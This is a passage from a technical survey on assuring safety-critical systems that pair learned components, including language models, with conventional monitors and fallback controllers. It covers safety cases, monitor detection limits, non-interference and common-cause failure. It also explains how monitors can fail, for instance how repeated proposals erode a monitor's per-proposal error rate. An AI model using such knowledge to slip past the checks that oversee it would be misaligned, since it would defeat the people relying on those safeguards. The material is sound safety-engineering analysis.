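A learned monitor can still make a system safer, and engineers might be able to justify SIL 1 for a specific, well-understood degradation. But neither of these designs supports assigning the monitor a higher level than the network it checks. It is more defensible to use a learned monitor where its mistakes cannot remove the main protection. In the taxiing aircraft, for example, a monitor that compared images with the training data helped decide when to hand control back, while conventional monitors continued to check the aircraft's position.

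### Language models that plan or advise

A language model can produce almost any text, so no simple model can do its task. If the system turns the text into an action with measurable limits, a surrogate can still check the action against those limits.

Suppose a language model reads a doctor's notes and proposes a dose of a drug whose safe limit is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. For a child who weighs 20 kg, a conventional program calculates a limit of 300 mg. If the model misplaces a decimal point and proposes 2,800 mg, the program rejects the dose, however convincing the model's explanation is. But the program has to take the weight from a trustworthy record. If it used the model's reading of the notes, and the model misread 20 kg as 60 kg, the limit would rise to 900 mg.

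A dose of 280 mg would pass this check, but it could still be dangerous if the child is allergic to the drug or had another dose an hour ago. Engineers can add rules for both cases if the hospital stores allergies and previous doses in a form the program can read. They cannot add a rule for a danger mentioned only in the notes, because interpreting the notes is the task they needed the language model for.

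The same division applies to robots. If a language model converts spoken instructions into movements, a conventional controller can limit the robot's speed to 0.25 m/s whenever a sensor detects a person nearby. This works for any instruction because the limit applies to the movement itself. But it would not stop the robot from handing a cup of cleaning fluid to a child who asked for a drink, because the harm would come from the fluid, however slowly the robot moved.

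When a component gives advice, there may be no physical quantity to limit. "You can wait until Monday" is a harmless answer to a question about a library book but a dangerous one for a person with chest pain, and a rule that checks only the answer cannot distinguish these cases. A designer could give a simple program the narrower task of showing an emergency number whenever a message mentions chest pain. The program would miss someone who writes that an elephant is sitting on their chest, and it would interrupt someone asking about a character in a novel who has chest pain.

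Using another language model to check the answer brings back all the problems of learned monitors. False alarms were a problem for the checkers in *MedPhysBench* even though calculations have a definite right answer, which medical advice often does not.

The remaining option is to restrict what the language model can output. Instead of writing its own advice, it could choose from 40 messages that doctors have approved. This prevents it from inventing a treatment, and a reviewer can read all 40 messages in an afternoon. But unless every message is safe for every patient, the system's safety still depends on which one the language model chooses. For example, "You can wait until Monday" may be safe advice for a sprained wrist but dangerous for a patient who needs urgent care.

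## What must a safety case for the pairing show?

A proof about a recoverable set or a test of a lidar detector supports only part of the claim that a system is safe. Developers combine such evidence in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The main claim, for example that a car will not hit a stationary obstacle, is too broad to check directly, so developers divide it into narrower claims until a proof, test or inspection can support each one.

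Reviewers then look for defeaters, reasons a claim might not hold. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for Britain's defence laboratory, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test in which the car hit the obstacle. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt it, such as finding that every test took place on a dry road. Developers can respond by changing the design, collecting more evidence or narrowing the claim, in this case to dry roads.

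### The three claims

Winther and Fredriksen consider a machine that a conventional controller already runs safely. Engineers want to add a learned component and keep the old controller as the fallback. To justify this, they have to support three claims:

- **Detection:** the monitor detects when the system is outside its defined bounds, and transfers control before the system becomes unsafe.
- **Recovery:** the existing controller can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
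- **Non-interference:** neither the learned component nor the monitor can make the existing controller fail.

None of these claims depends on how well the learned component performs. Winther and Fredriksen conclude that it doesn't matter whether the component keeps learning while in service.

### Detecting a departure in time

In the stopping-distance example, the monitor must switch to the fallback controller when a car travelling at 20 m/s is 63.7 m from an obstacle. The evidence for detection would include the proof of that switching rule, measurements of the sensors' largest errors and the longest time the monitor takes to run. Engineers could also test the worst case by replacing the network with a program that always accelerates, without waiting for the network to make a mistake.

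All this evidence concerns the bounds that somebody wrote down. If the hazard analysis considered only obstacles ahead, the monitor could work perfectly and still brake so sharply that a lorry hits the car from behind. Testing against the requirements will not reveal a missing one. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends a hazard log that lists, for every intolerable hazard, how it could arise, how the system detects it, what the fallback is, which test covers it and what change would require a new check. The log exposes any listed hazard that has no detector, but developers need other ways to find hazards that nobody thought of, such as a separate hazard analysis by a different team and accident records from similar machines.

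The bounds also depend on assumptions about operating conditions, and the monitor may have to check those too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what developers should specify for each monitored condition. The table applies the list to the assumption that the car can brake at 4 m/s² or more.

| What to specify | Example for the car |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The brakes can slow the car at 4 m/s² or more |
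| Signal and update rate | Road temperature, once per second |
| Threshold | Below 3 °C |
| Response and deadline | Slow to 10 m/s within 10 seconds |
| Who confirms that the problem is over | The driver |

At 10 m/s, the car could stop in 55 m even if ice reduced its deceleration to 1 m/s². But it has to slow down before it reaches the ice, and a cold, dry road can give the same temperature reading as an icy one. The monitor would therefore slow the car on many roads with good grip.

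Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Let α be the chance that the monitor permits it when it is dangerous, and β the chance that the monitor refuses it when it is safe. If δ measures how well the monitor's information distinguishes the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), then

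α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If dry and icy roads look identical to the monitor, δ is 0. A monitor that permits the dangerous action on at most 1% of icy roads must then block it on at least 99% of dry ones. Changing the threshold or the algorithm cannot avoid this, so the car needs a better sensor.

A monitor that is reliable for single proposals can also fail over repeated ones. This matters for planners, including those based on language models, that suggest another action after each rejection. Wan and colleagues describe a monitor that wrongly accepts a dangerous action 5% of the time. If every proposal is dangerous and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k proposals is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty, even if the planner isn't trying to defeat the monitor.

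The paper's remedy is for the monitor to calculate the whole set of permitted actions before it checks any proposal. The risk is then the chance that this set contains a dangerous action, which further proposals cannot increase. The acceleration limit from the barrier function works this way, because it depends only on the car's speed and gap. The paper is still a draft, but the arithmetic behind the warning is simple. A safety case that quotes a monitor's error rate per proposal should therefore also limit the number of proposals or show that repeated attempts do not increase the risk.

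### Recovery by a controller that is usually idle

Winther and Fredriksen say that engineers have to show separately that the existing controller remains safe as a fallback. It may have operated safely for years, but in a different role. As a fallback, it takes over only when the system is approaching danger, in a state that the network created. For example, a conventional controller that always kept a car 90 m from the vehicle ahead has never had to brake from 64 m.

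The main support would be a proof that the monitor's bounds lie within the recoverable set. Engineers should also test recovery from states near the edge of that set, including combinations of speed, steering and road slope that the old controller would have avoided. They have to check how the controller starts too, because many controllers adjust their commands using a running total of past errors. If that total keeps growing while the network is driving, the controller's first command after the switch could be far too strong.

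The switch may be the least tested part of the system. Engineers might test the monitor in simulation and the brakes on a track without checking that the fallback's command reaches the brakes while the network is still sending its own. *Physical AI* (2026) calls for both individual and integrated testing because a single sensing, modelling or timing failure can undermine several safeguards. A switch that operates once a year could also break and stay broken for months before it is needed. The car could test the switch every time it starts, but a stationary test would not cover everything that can go wrong at 20 m/s.

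### Keeping the fallback intact

Winther and Fredriksen write that engineers already make non-interference claims for conventional safety functions, but that these claims are not trivial. The most obvious defeaters are shared memory and shared processor time. Using separate computers removes both. On a single computer, engineers can test the separation by deliberately making the network overload the processor or write to forbidden memory.

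The network must also have no way to send commands to the machine except through the monitor. Wan and colleagues' guarantee depends on this "no bypass" rule, among other conditions. A maintenance connection that lets the network's computer command the engine directly would break this rule, however good the monitor is. The rule also forbids the monitor from relying on information from the learned component, such as a language model's reading of a child's weight.

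Some interference is physical. If a network brakes frequently on a long descent, the brakes can overheat and provide less deceleration when the fallback controller needs them. Memory protection would not prevent this, so engineers would have to monitor the brake temperature or assume hot brakes when they calculate the recoverable set.

The monitor can also disable the fallback. If the monitor crashes while the switch is set to the network, the fallback never takes over. A common defence is a simple hardware timer that selects the fallback unless the monitor keeps sending a signal. The timer then becomes part of the safety case, and engineers have to test it like the rest of the switch.

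The proofs still hold after the network is retrained, but the new version might need more computing time or use the brakes more often. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* therefore bases the decision to release a system on a safety case for its complete configuration. Developers could keep most of the argument and recheck the parts that involve shared resources.

### What independence means

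Two models on separate computers can still fail at the same time, for example when fog blinds both their sensors. Non-interference only means that one model cannot make the other fail. To claim independence, developers also have to show that no common cause is likely to make both fail. The table gives examples of common causes in design, data, sensors and hardware.

| What the models might share | How one cause could defeat both | Possible defence |
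|---|---|---|
| Design | Both follow a specification that assumes flat roads | A separate hazard analysis and a different method |
| Data | Engineers set the surrogate's thresholds using the summer recordings that trained the network | Separate recordings that include winter |
| Sensors | Low sun dazzles a camera that both use | A different type of sensor, such as lidar |
| Hardware | One power supply feeds both computers | Separate computers and power supplies |

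Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using different types of input and different computers, but they also warn that different sensors may find the same situations difficult. Where some dependence remains, they suggest that developers justify how much there is and account for it. In their example, a majority vote of five independent sensors that are each right 90% of the time would be right 99.1% of the time. But if all five had learned from data without overturned lorries, they might all miss the same lorry, and the vote would be no better than a single sensor.

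Bloomfield and Rushby go further and argue that nobody can validate a claim that failures are independent. This is a serious problem for designs that rely on a vote, but less so for a pairing in which the network gets no credit. There, developers need to show that the surrogate works in the conditions in which the network fails, not that the two fail independently. A surrogate that works on 99.9% of days could still be useless if it fails on the same foggy days as the network. Tests of the surrogate should therefore concentrate on conditions that are difficult for the network.

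### With and without a separate safety function

Winther and Fredriksen consider two systems to which engineers might add AI. In the first, a safety function separate from the controller already protects the machine. In the second, the controller itself keeps the machine safe. The three claims above apply to the second system.

Suppose a chemical reactor has a conventional temperature controller and an independent trip that cuts the heating at 180 °C. Engineers add a neural network to control the temperature, and a monitor that returns control to the conventional controller if the temperature drifts too far. If the network overheats the reactor and the monitor misses it, the trip cuts the heating and the plant loses a batch. This is mainly a reliability problem, since the system stops doing its job but nobody gets hurt. The monitor and the conventional controller are there to prevent unnecessary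 shutdowns. For safety, Winther and Fredriksen require engineers to show only that the network and the monitor cannot affect the trip.

If the reactor had no trip, the same error would be a safety problem. The monitor would have to detect the rising temperature, and the old controller would have to cool the reactor in time. Winther and Fredriksen prefer a system with a separate safety function but consider one without it viable in many situations. They say its viability depends mainly on how quickly the system can change state. The monitor has plenty of time if a large tank warms by 1 °C per minute, but may not have enough if a reaction can run away in two seconds.

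The claim that safety stays "as before" when a separate safety function exists depends on how often the learned component triggers that function. Suppose the trip fails once in 1,000 demands. If the old controller triggered it once a year, an overheated reactor would go unprotected about once in 1,000 years. If the network and its monitor let the temperature reach 180 °C once a month, this would happen about once in 83 years, even though the trip itself is unchanged. The safety case therefore needs a limit on how often the learned component may trigger the safety function, and evidence that the system stays within it.

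It can also be hard to tell which of the two situations a system is in. In Winther and Fredriksen's example, AI can run a car's adaptive cruise control because a separate collision-avoidance function keeps the car safe. They suggest this function could use lidar or radar with simple rules. However, the lidar detector in Perception Simplex provides a guarantee only for obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and only up to a certain speed. A car that relied on this detector would have a separate safety function for a broken-down lorry but not for a cyclist who swerves into its path.

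### The monitor templates of 2021

Bloomfield and colleagues' templates address similar issues but divide the argument differently. Their example is a learned sensor with a monitor around it, and the argument has three branches: the sensor has the required properties, the guards detect when the system is leaving its permitted region, and the recovery actions bring it back. The argument must also justify the claim that the three parts work together. Unlike Winther and Fredriksen's argument, it includes evidence about the learned component itself.

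The templates also divide detection among three types of guard:

- An environment guard checks whether conditions are suitable for the learned component, such as whether there is enough light for a drone's camera.
- A health guard looks for signs that the component is struggling. For example, it can alter the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer and measure how often the answer changes.
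- A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against known limits, such as a maximum speed that depends on the weather.

Each type of guard can miss problems that another would catch. A network might give the same wrong answer to every slightly altered version of an unfamiliar image. The health guard would then detect no problem, but an environment guard might detect the unusual conditions. A behaviour guard may miss erratic answers if each one stays within the limits. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because the guards need more assurance than the sensor and learning could make their behaviour impossible to verify.

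The most useful part of the templates is probably the list of defeaters, which draws on workshops with safety experts. It includes guards that take too long to run, guards that intervene so readily that they create new dangers, and monitors that become outdated as the sensors or surroundings change. Winther and Fredriksen's three claims are easier to remember, but they offer no comparable help in finding what could be wrong with them. The templates' suggested remedies are less impressive, because several amount to more testing or an independent review, and developers must decide how much is enough.

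### Does the learned component need its own safety case?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers need to thoroughly understand how critical components work inside. Because engineers cannot understand a neural network that well, they should design the system to rely on it as little as possible. The pair's later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), says that attention is moving from using AI safely to making AI itself safe, the opposite of what is needed. Winther and Fredriksen agree, and add that making the AI itself safe tends to restrict what it can do.

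The opposing view is that some systems have to rely on a learned component for safety, so developers need a systematic way to justify that. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is a prominent example. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide it into six stages, each of which produces part of the safety case:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
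2. Translate them into measurable requirements for the model.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Justify how the developers trained and selected the model.
5. Verify the model with data that its developers have not used.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements once it is part of the real system.

They illustrate the method with a network that detects stop signs. It has to detect a sign within 80 m in 95% of video frames, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 m. The developers translate these requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of detection accuracy. The network has to reach that score in specified levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. In the last stage, they repeat the tests on the car's computer, because shrinking the network to fit can make it less accurate.

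The example also shows that the wording of a requirement matters. A car that travels at 20 m/s and needs 60 m to stop has only one second to recognise a stop sign 80 m away. If testers averaged the results over all frames, a network could reach 95% while missing one sign in twenty in every frame, and the car would drive past that sign. To prevent this, the requirement would have to apply to each sign separately.

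AMLAS makes the safety argument for a learned component explicit, but the evidence is still limited. Most of the verification comes from tests, and Paterson and colleagues list precise safety metrics, data justification and monitor design as open questions. Developers could therefore follow every stage and produce a well-organised safety case whose evidence still falls far short of what a high integrity level needs.

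The two views overlap. Hawkins and colleagues note that if a component without machine learning provides redundancy, the learned component may need less assurance. AMLAS requires the surrounding system to detect the learned component's predictable errors and respond safely. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some monitors may need machine learning too, in which case developers have to assure a learned component anyway. Paterson and colleagues criticize the 2021 templates mainly on practical grounds, because the templates do not explain how to connect the safety argument with the way developers build a model.

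Developers can choose between the two approaches separately for each hazard. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* recommends using the hazard log to identify which critical hazards still depend on the learned component. For a car with a lidar detector as its surrogate, the result might look like this:

| Hazard | What the surrogate covers | What the learned component has to show |
|---|---|---|
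| Hitting a broken-down lorry | All cases within the detector's speed and weather limits | That it does not interfere with the surrogate or trigger it too often |
| Hitting a cyclist who swerves into the road | No guaranteed protection | That it detects and predicts moving road users well enough |
| Driving past a stop sign | Only signs on a trusted map, if the car has one | That it detects all other signs well enough |

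For the lorry, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is sufficient, and a full AMLAS case for the network would add little to the safety claim. The other two hazards need something like AMLAS, unless the developers restrict where the car can drive.

A component that keeps learning in service is harder to fit into AMLAS, which focuses on models that finish learning before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to components that learn by trial and error, with a delivery vehicle as the example, but leaves a demonstration on a physical robot to future work. For now, the case for letting a component keep learning is much stronger when a surrogate covers every hazard the component could cause.

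## How safe is the pair, in numbers?

A demand is a situation in which the system must respond correctly to prevent harm, such as an obstacle appearing in front of a car. Suppose a learned component fails dangerously on one demand in 1,000, and its surrogate fails on one in 100. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a failure rate for the pair of one demand in 100,000, but this is valid only if the two fail independently.

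That is correct only if the two models fail independently. If every failure of the learned component falls among the 1% of demands that also defeat the surrogate, the pair fails on one demand in 1,000, and the surrogate adds no protection. If the failures never overlap, the pair never fails. The two failure probabilities alone do not determine where the pair falls between these extremes.

### Hard inputs are hard for both models

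The standard explanation of why failures overlap comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In their model, every demand x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a program written for the task would fail on it. Two teams may work without any contact, but their programs still face the same difficult demands. On average,

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

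The first term is the product of the two failure probabilities. The second is zero only if all demands are equally difficult, so in practice the probability that the pair fails is higher than that product.

For example, suppose 1% of demands occur in fog, and a program for the task has a 10% chance of failing on each of those and never fails on the others. Two such programs both fail on 1% of the foggy demands (10% × 10%), which is one in 10,000 of all demands. Each program fails on 0.1% of all demands, so multiplying their overall failure rates would wrongly give one in a million.

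A surrogate usually works differently from the learned component, so the demands that are hard for one may be easy for the other. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether demands that are harder for one model tend to be harder for the other. It can be negative, in which case the two fail together less often than multiplying their failure probabilities would predict. Engineers can rarely calculate the covariance, because they would need to know how hard each demand is for each model. A review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that a second, different version improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

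### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence is a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

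Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

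Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one program overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' mathematical knowledge, not to the specification, so a clearer specification would probably not have prevented them.

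The experiment covered one small task, most of the students had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They obtained 48 acceptable programs from a range of AI models in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

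However, redundancy still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average fell from 387 to 131 per million. In both experiments, all the programs did the same task. A surrogate with a narrower task might share fewer failures with the learned component, but neither experiment measured that.

### A surrogate that might be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It only had to keep failures to at most one demand in 1,000. The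 secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might be able to argue that it has no design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call a system perfect if no design fault will ever cause it to fail dangerously, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the learned component fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the surrogate is not perfect. Then

P(pair fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

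The argument has four steps:

1. The pair fails only if both models fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect surrogate never fails, so the pair can fail only if the surrogate is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect surrogate fails whenever the learned component does. The pair then fails whenever the learned component fails and the surrogate is imperfect.
4. The surrogate's design is either perfect or imperfect, and this does not change from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of the learned component on one demand therefore says nothing about whether the surrogate is perfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

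The fourth step fails for ordinary failure probabilities. When the learned component fails, the demand is more likely to be a hard one, so the surrogate is more likely to fail on it too. But the difficulty of the demand does not affect whether the surrogate contains a fault. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares this to drawing one ball from an urn of possible demands and another from an urn of programs that the developers might have written, where the colour of the first ball does not affect the colour of the second.

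If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, the pair fails on at most 0.00001 of demands, or one in 100,000. The tempting calculation gives the same number, but with a different meaning. Suppose a fleet of cars, all with the same surrogate, meets a million demands per year. The bound allows an average of ten failures per year, but this average combines a 99% chance of no failures with a 1% chance of up to 1,000.

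The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The surrogate's safety requirement is right. A program that perfectly implements the wrong requirement can still let an accident happen.
- The figure for p_A comes from demands like those in service. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for values down to about 10⁻⁴. For 0.001, it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident. For a learned classifier, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the equivalent figure as the chance of misclassifying a random input, where common inputs count for more than rare ones.
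- Hardware breakdowns and any parts that the two models share need separate figures.
- The assessor's doubts about the two models are unconnected. If the network fails unexpectedly in tests, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so have less confidence in the surrogate as well.

### Why a SIL is not a probability of perfection

The surrogate's safety integrity level (SIL) does not give p_B. A SIL target limits how often a safety function fails, whereas p_B is the chance that the surrogate has any dangerous design fault. The upper limit for SIL 2 is one failure in 100 demands, the same number as the 0.01 in the example. But a surrogate whose design makes it fail on one demand in 100 certainly has a fault, so its p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than for the learned component alone.

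Evidence for a low p_B would include a precise specification of the safety property, a proof that the program satisfies it, and tests without failures. A single test failure disproves the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say developers then have to replace the surrogate completely. They consider p_B values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. An assessor who is only 95% confident that the surrogate has no dangerous faults would have to use a p_B of 0.05, which raises the pair's failure probability to 0.00005.

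Assessors will not know p_A and p_B exactly either. Littlewood and Povyakalo showed in 2013 that assessors can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.001 and 95% confident that p_B is below 0.01, they can be at least 90% confident that the pair's failure probability is below 0.00001, even if the two doubts are dependent.

A harder problem is that testing can do little to establish perfection. A program that runs for years without failing may be perfect, or it may have a fault that causes a failure once in a billion demands. In the worst case, Zhao and colleagues found, even an endless series of successful tests does not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore replace it with "quasi-perfection", which means that the surrogate's failure probability per demand is below some very small number ε. If p_B is now the chance that the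 surrogate is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(pair fails on a demand) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

The extra term allows for the surrogate's rare failures all coinciding with failures of the learned component. For a reactor expected to face 100 demands in its lifetime, Zhao and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁴, which gives a 99% chance of no failures. In the example with 0.001 and 0.01, this would raise the bound from 0.00001 to about 0.00011. A fleet that meets millions of demands needs a much smaller ε. With 10⁻⁶, the bound would be about 0.000011.

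### Failures with a shared cause

The calculation so far leaves out causes that make both models fail at once. Suppose a faulty sensor that both models use causes 5% of the learned component's failures, and the surrogate never catches these. These failures add 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 to the total. The other 95% add 0.00095 × 0.01 = 0.0000095. The total is about 0.00006, six times the original figure, and the shared sensor accounts for 84% of it.

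A better surrogate would hardly help, as the table shows.

| Assumptions | Failure probability per demand |
|---|---|
| No shared cause | 0.000010 |
| 5% of the learned component's failures come from the shared sensor | 0.000060 |
| The same, but the surrogate is ten times less likely to be imperfect | 0.000051 |
| The original surrogate, but only 1% of failures come from the shared sensor | 0.000020 |

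In this example, the developers would gain much more from a second type of sensor than from another year of proving the surrogate correct.

Some shared causes of failure are harder to find than a shared sensor. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two of its four engines over Europe in 2005 because their fuel tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The active fuel control computer could no longer send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored the device's alarm unless both fuel control computers had failed. This condition made the monitor depend on the computers it was supposed to back up. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added it to avoid false alarms.

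Because nobody can list every such cause, Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding a fixed allowance of about 0.00001 per demand, based on a limit used in Britain's civil nuclear industry. This doubles the figure from 0.00001 to 0.00002, and no improvement to either model can bring the total below the allowance. Littlewood and Rushby believe good design can reduce the allowance for shared parts if the monitor is simple and checks safety properties directly.

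### Errors outside the surrogate's reach

A surrogate can have perfect software and still miss dangerous errors. When the interval check accepts a stopping distance of 42 m on a wet road, the program works as its designers intended, but its coverage is incomplete. Coverage is the share of the learned component's dangerous errors that the surrogate catches. Littlewood and Rushby warn against including incomplete coverage in the probability of imperfection, because how well a check detects the real danger varies from one demand to the next.

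If c is the coverage of a surrogate without design faults, and the two models share no causes of failure, the bound becomes

P(pair fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × [(1 − c) + c × p_B].

With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, this gives:

| Coverage | Failure probability per demand | Improvement over the learned component alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000010 | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 0.000011 | 91 times |
| 99% | 0.000020 | 50 times |
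| 90% | 0.000109 | 9 times |

With 90% coverage, even a surrogate that is certain to have no design faults can make the system only ten times safer.

Coverage is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least 99%, engineers need about 300 independent dangerous errors, and the surrogate must catch them all. A learned component that fails on one demand in 1,000 would take about 300,000 demands to produce that many. Engineers can create errors artificially, but the result then depends on which errors they choose.

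Retraining may also invalidate a measured coverage, because the new network may make different kinds of error. Coverage is easier to defend if it comes from an argument about the machine, like the proof of the car's switching rule.

### From failures per demand to failures per hour

As with the reactor's trip, how often people are in danger also depends on how often the learned component triggers its protection. Suppose it produces an unsafe output once per 100 hours of operation. A system that runs continuously would then place about 88 demands per year on its surrogate, and a car driven for an hour a day would place nearly four. IEC 61508 allows engineers to judge a safety function by its probability of failure per demand only in low-demand mode (no more than one demand per year). Both systems exceed this limit, so engineers have to judge the surrogate by its dangerous failures per hour.

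If the surrogate misses 6% of unsafe outputs, as in the shared-sensor example, one unsafe output gets through about every 1,700 hours, or 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. This rate is 60 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The table shows how the result changes with the learned component's error rate. The last column uses the upper limit for SIL 2, 10⁻⁶ per hour.

| Unsafe outputs from the learned component | Missed per hour if the surrogate misses 6% | Share it could miss and stay within SIL 2 |
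|---|---|---|
| One per hour | 6 × 10⁻² | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One per 100 hours | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |
| One per 10,000 hours | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 100 |

The learned component's reliability therefore still matters for safety, even if the surrogate is built to a much higher standard. If the component makes errors ten times as often, the share of those errors that the surrogate misses must fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the pair equally safe.

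Engineers also have to decide what counts as one demand. A network that gives ten outputs per second and misjudges a wet road for five seconds produces 50 unsafe outputs, but these are not 50 independent tests of the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues count a demand on a reactor's protection system as the whole episode from when the reactor leaves safe operation until it shuts down, instead of one cycle of the control program.

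Hardware breakdowns need a different calculation. Suppose the surrogate's computer breaks down once in a million hours, on average, and nobody notices. If the network produces an unsafe output once per 100 hours, the next one will probably arrive within days, and the surrogate won't stop it. The breakdowns therefore add about 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and a yearly inspection would usually come too late to prevent them. For an emergency shutdown needed once in ten years, the same inspection would find about 95% of breakdowns before the shutdown is next needed.

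The total risk also includes accidents that the surrogate causes. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight in which a monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover from a series of stalls. As specified, the monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. In a car, if the surrogate brakes hard for no reason once per 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of these interventions causes a crash, the surrogate adds 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour.

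### Giving the learned component a share of the budget

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes a way to account for the learned component's failures without a surrogate. Conventional practice treats software faults as systematic and relies on careful development to make them negligible, so the permitted rate of random failures only has to cover hardware. Braband and Schäbe argue that machine learning is essentially statistics and will always have some probability of error, so they would assign part of the permitted rate to the learned component. For instance, if a SIL 2 function may fail dangerously 10⁻⁶ times per hour, its designers could assign half of that rate to the network and half to the hardware.

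To illustrate how an assessor might calculate the network's error rate, Braband and Schäbe use a program that sorts objects into two groups based on one measurement. If the measurements in each group follow a bell curve and the dividing line is three standard deviations from each average, the program puts about 0.13% of objects in the wrong group. The calculation works because they assume they know the true curves, and they call the example academic. Nobody has an equivalent description of all the images a car's camera might record.

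The alternative is to observe the system in service, but they say this would take 3 million hours of failure-free operation for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. They consider these totals hard to reach and conclude that assessors have to analyse the model itself. Engineers do not yet know how to do this for a large network. The proposal sets a clear target for the learned component but does not make it easier to meet.

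A surrogate can reduce the testing needed to show that a network is safe enough. To show with 99% confidence that the network fails fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, half of the SIL 2 limit, engineers would need 9.2 million hours without a failure, or 21 years with 50 units running continuously. If a surrogate caught 99% of the network's dangerous errors, the network could fail 100 times as often, and the same 50 units could finish the test in 11 weeks. However, the 1% that the surrogate misses has to include every error missed through design faults, shared causes or gaps in coverage. If the surrogate missed 6% instead, the test would take about 15 months.

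## What do standards and regulators accept?

Developers of a pairing usually have to convince a certification body, a customer or a regulator that it is safe. These assessors use standards, which are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator makes them binding. Several standards allow a learned component with no integrity level if the safety requirement is assigned to something else, but the conditions differ between standards.

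### Classes and usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The most general document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024 that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted without changes. BSI, the British standards body, still listed it as current in August 2026. A technical report sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it.

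TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well engineers can assure it:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows which extra methods would be.

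One component can belong to more than one class. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

TR 5469 also assigns a usage level, which depends on what the system uses the AI for. The examples in the table are for a car.

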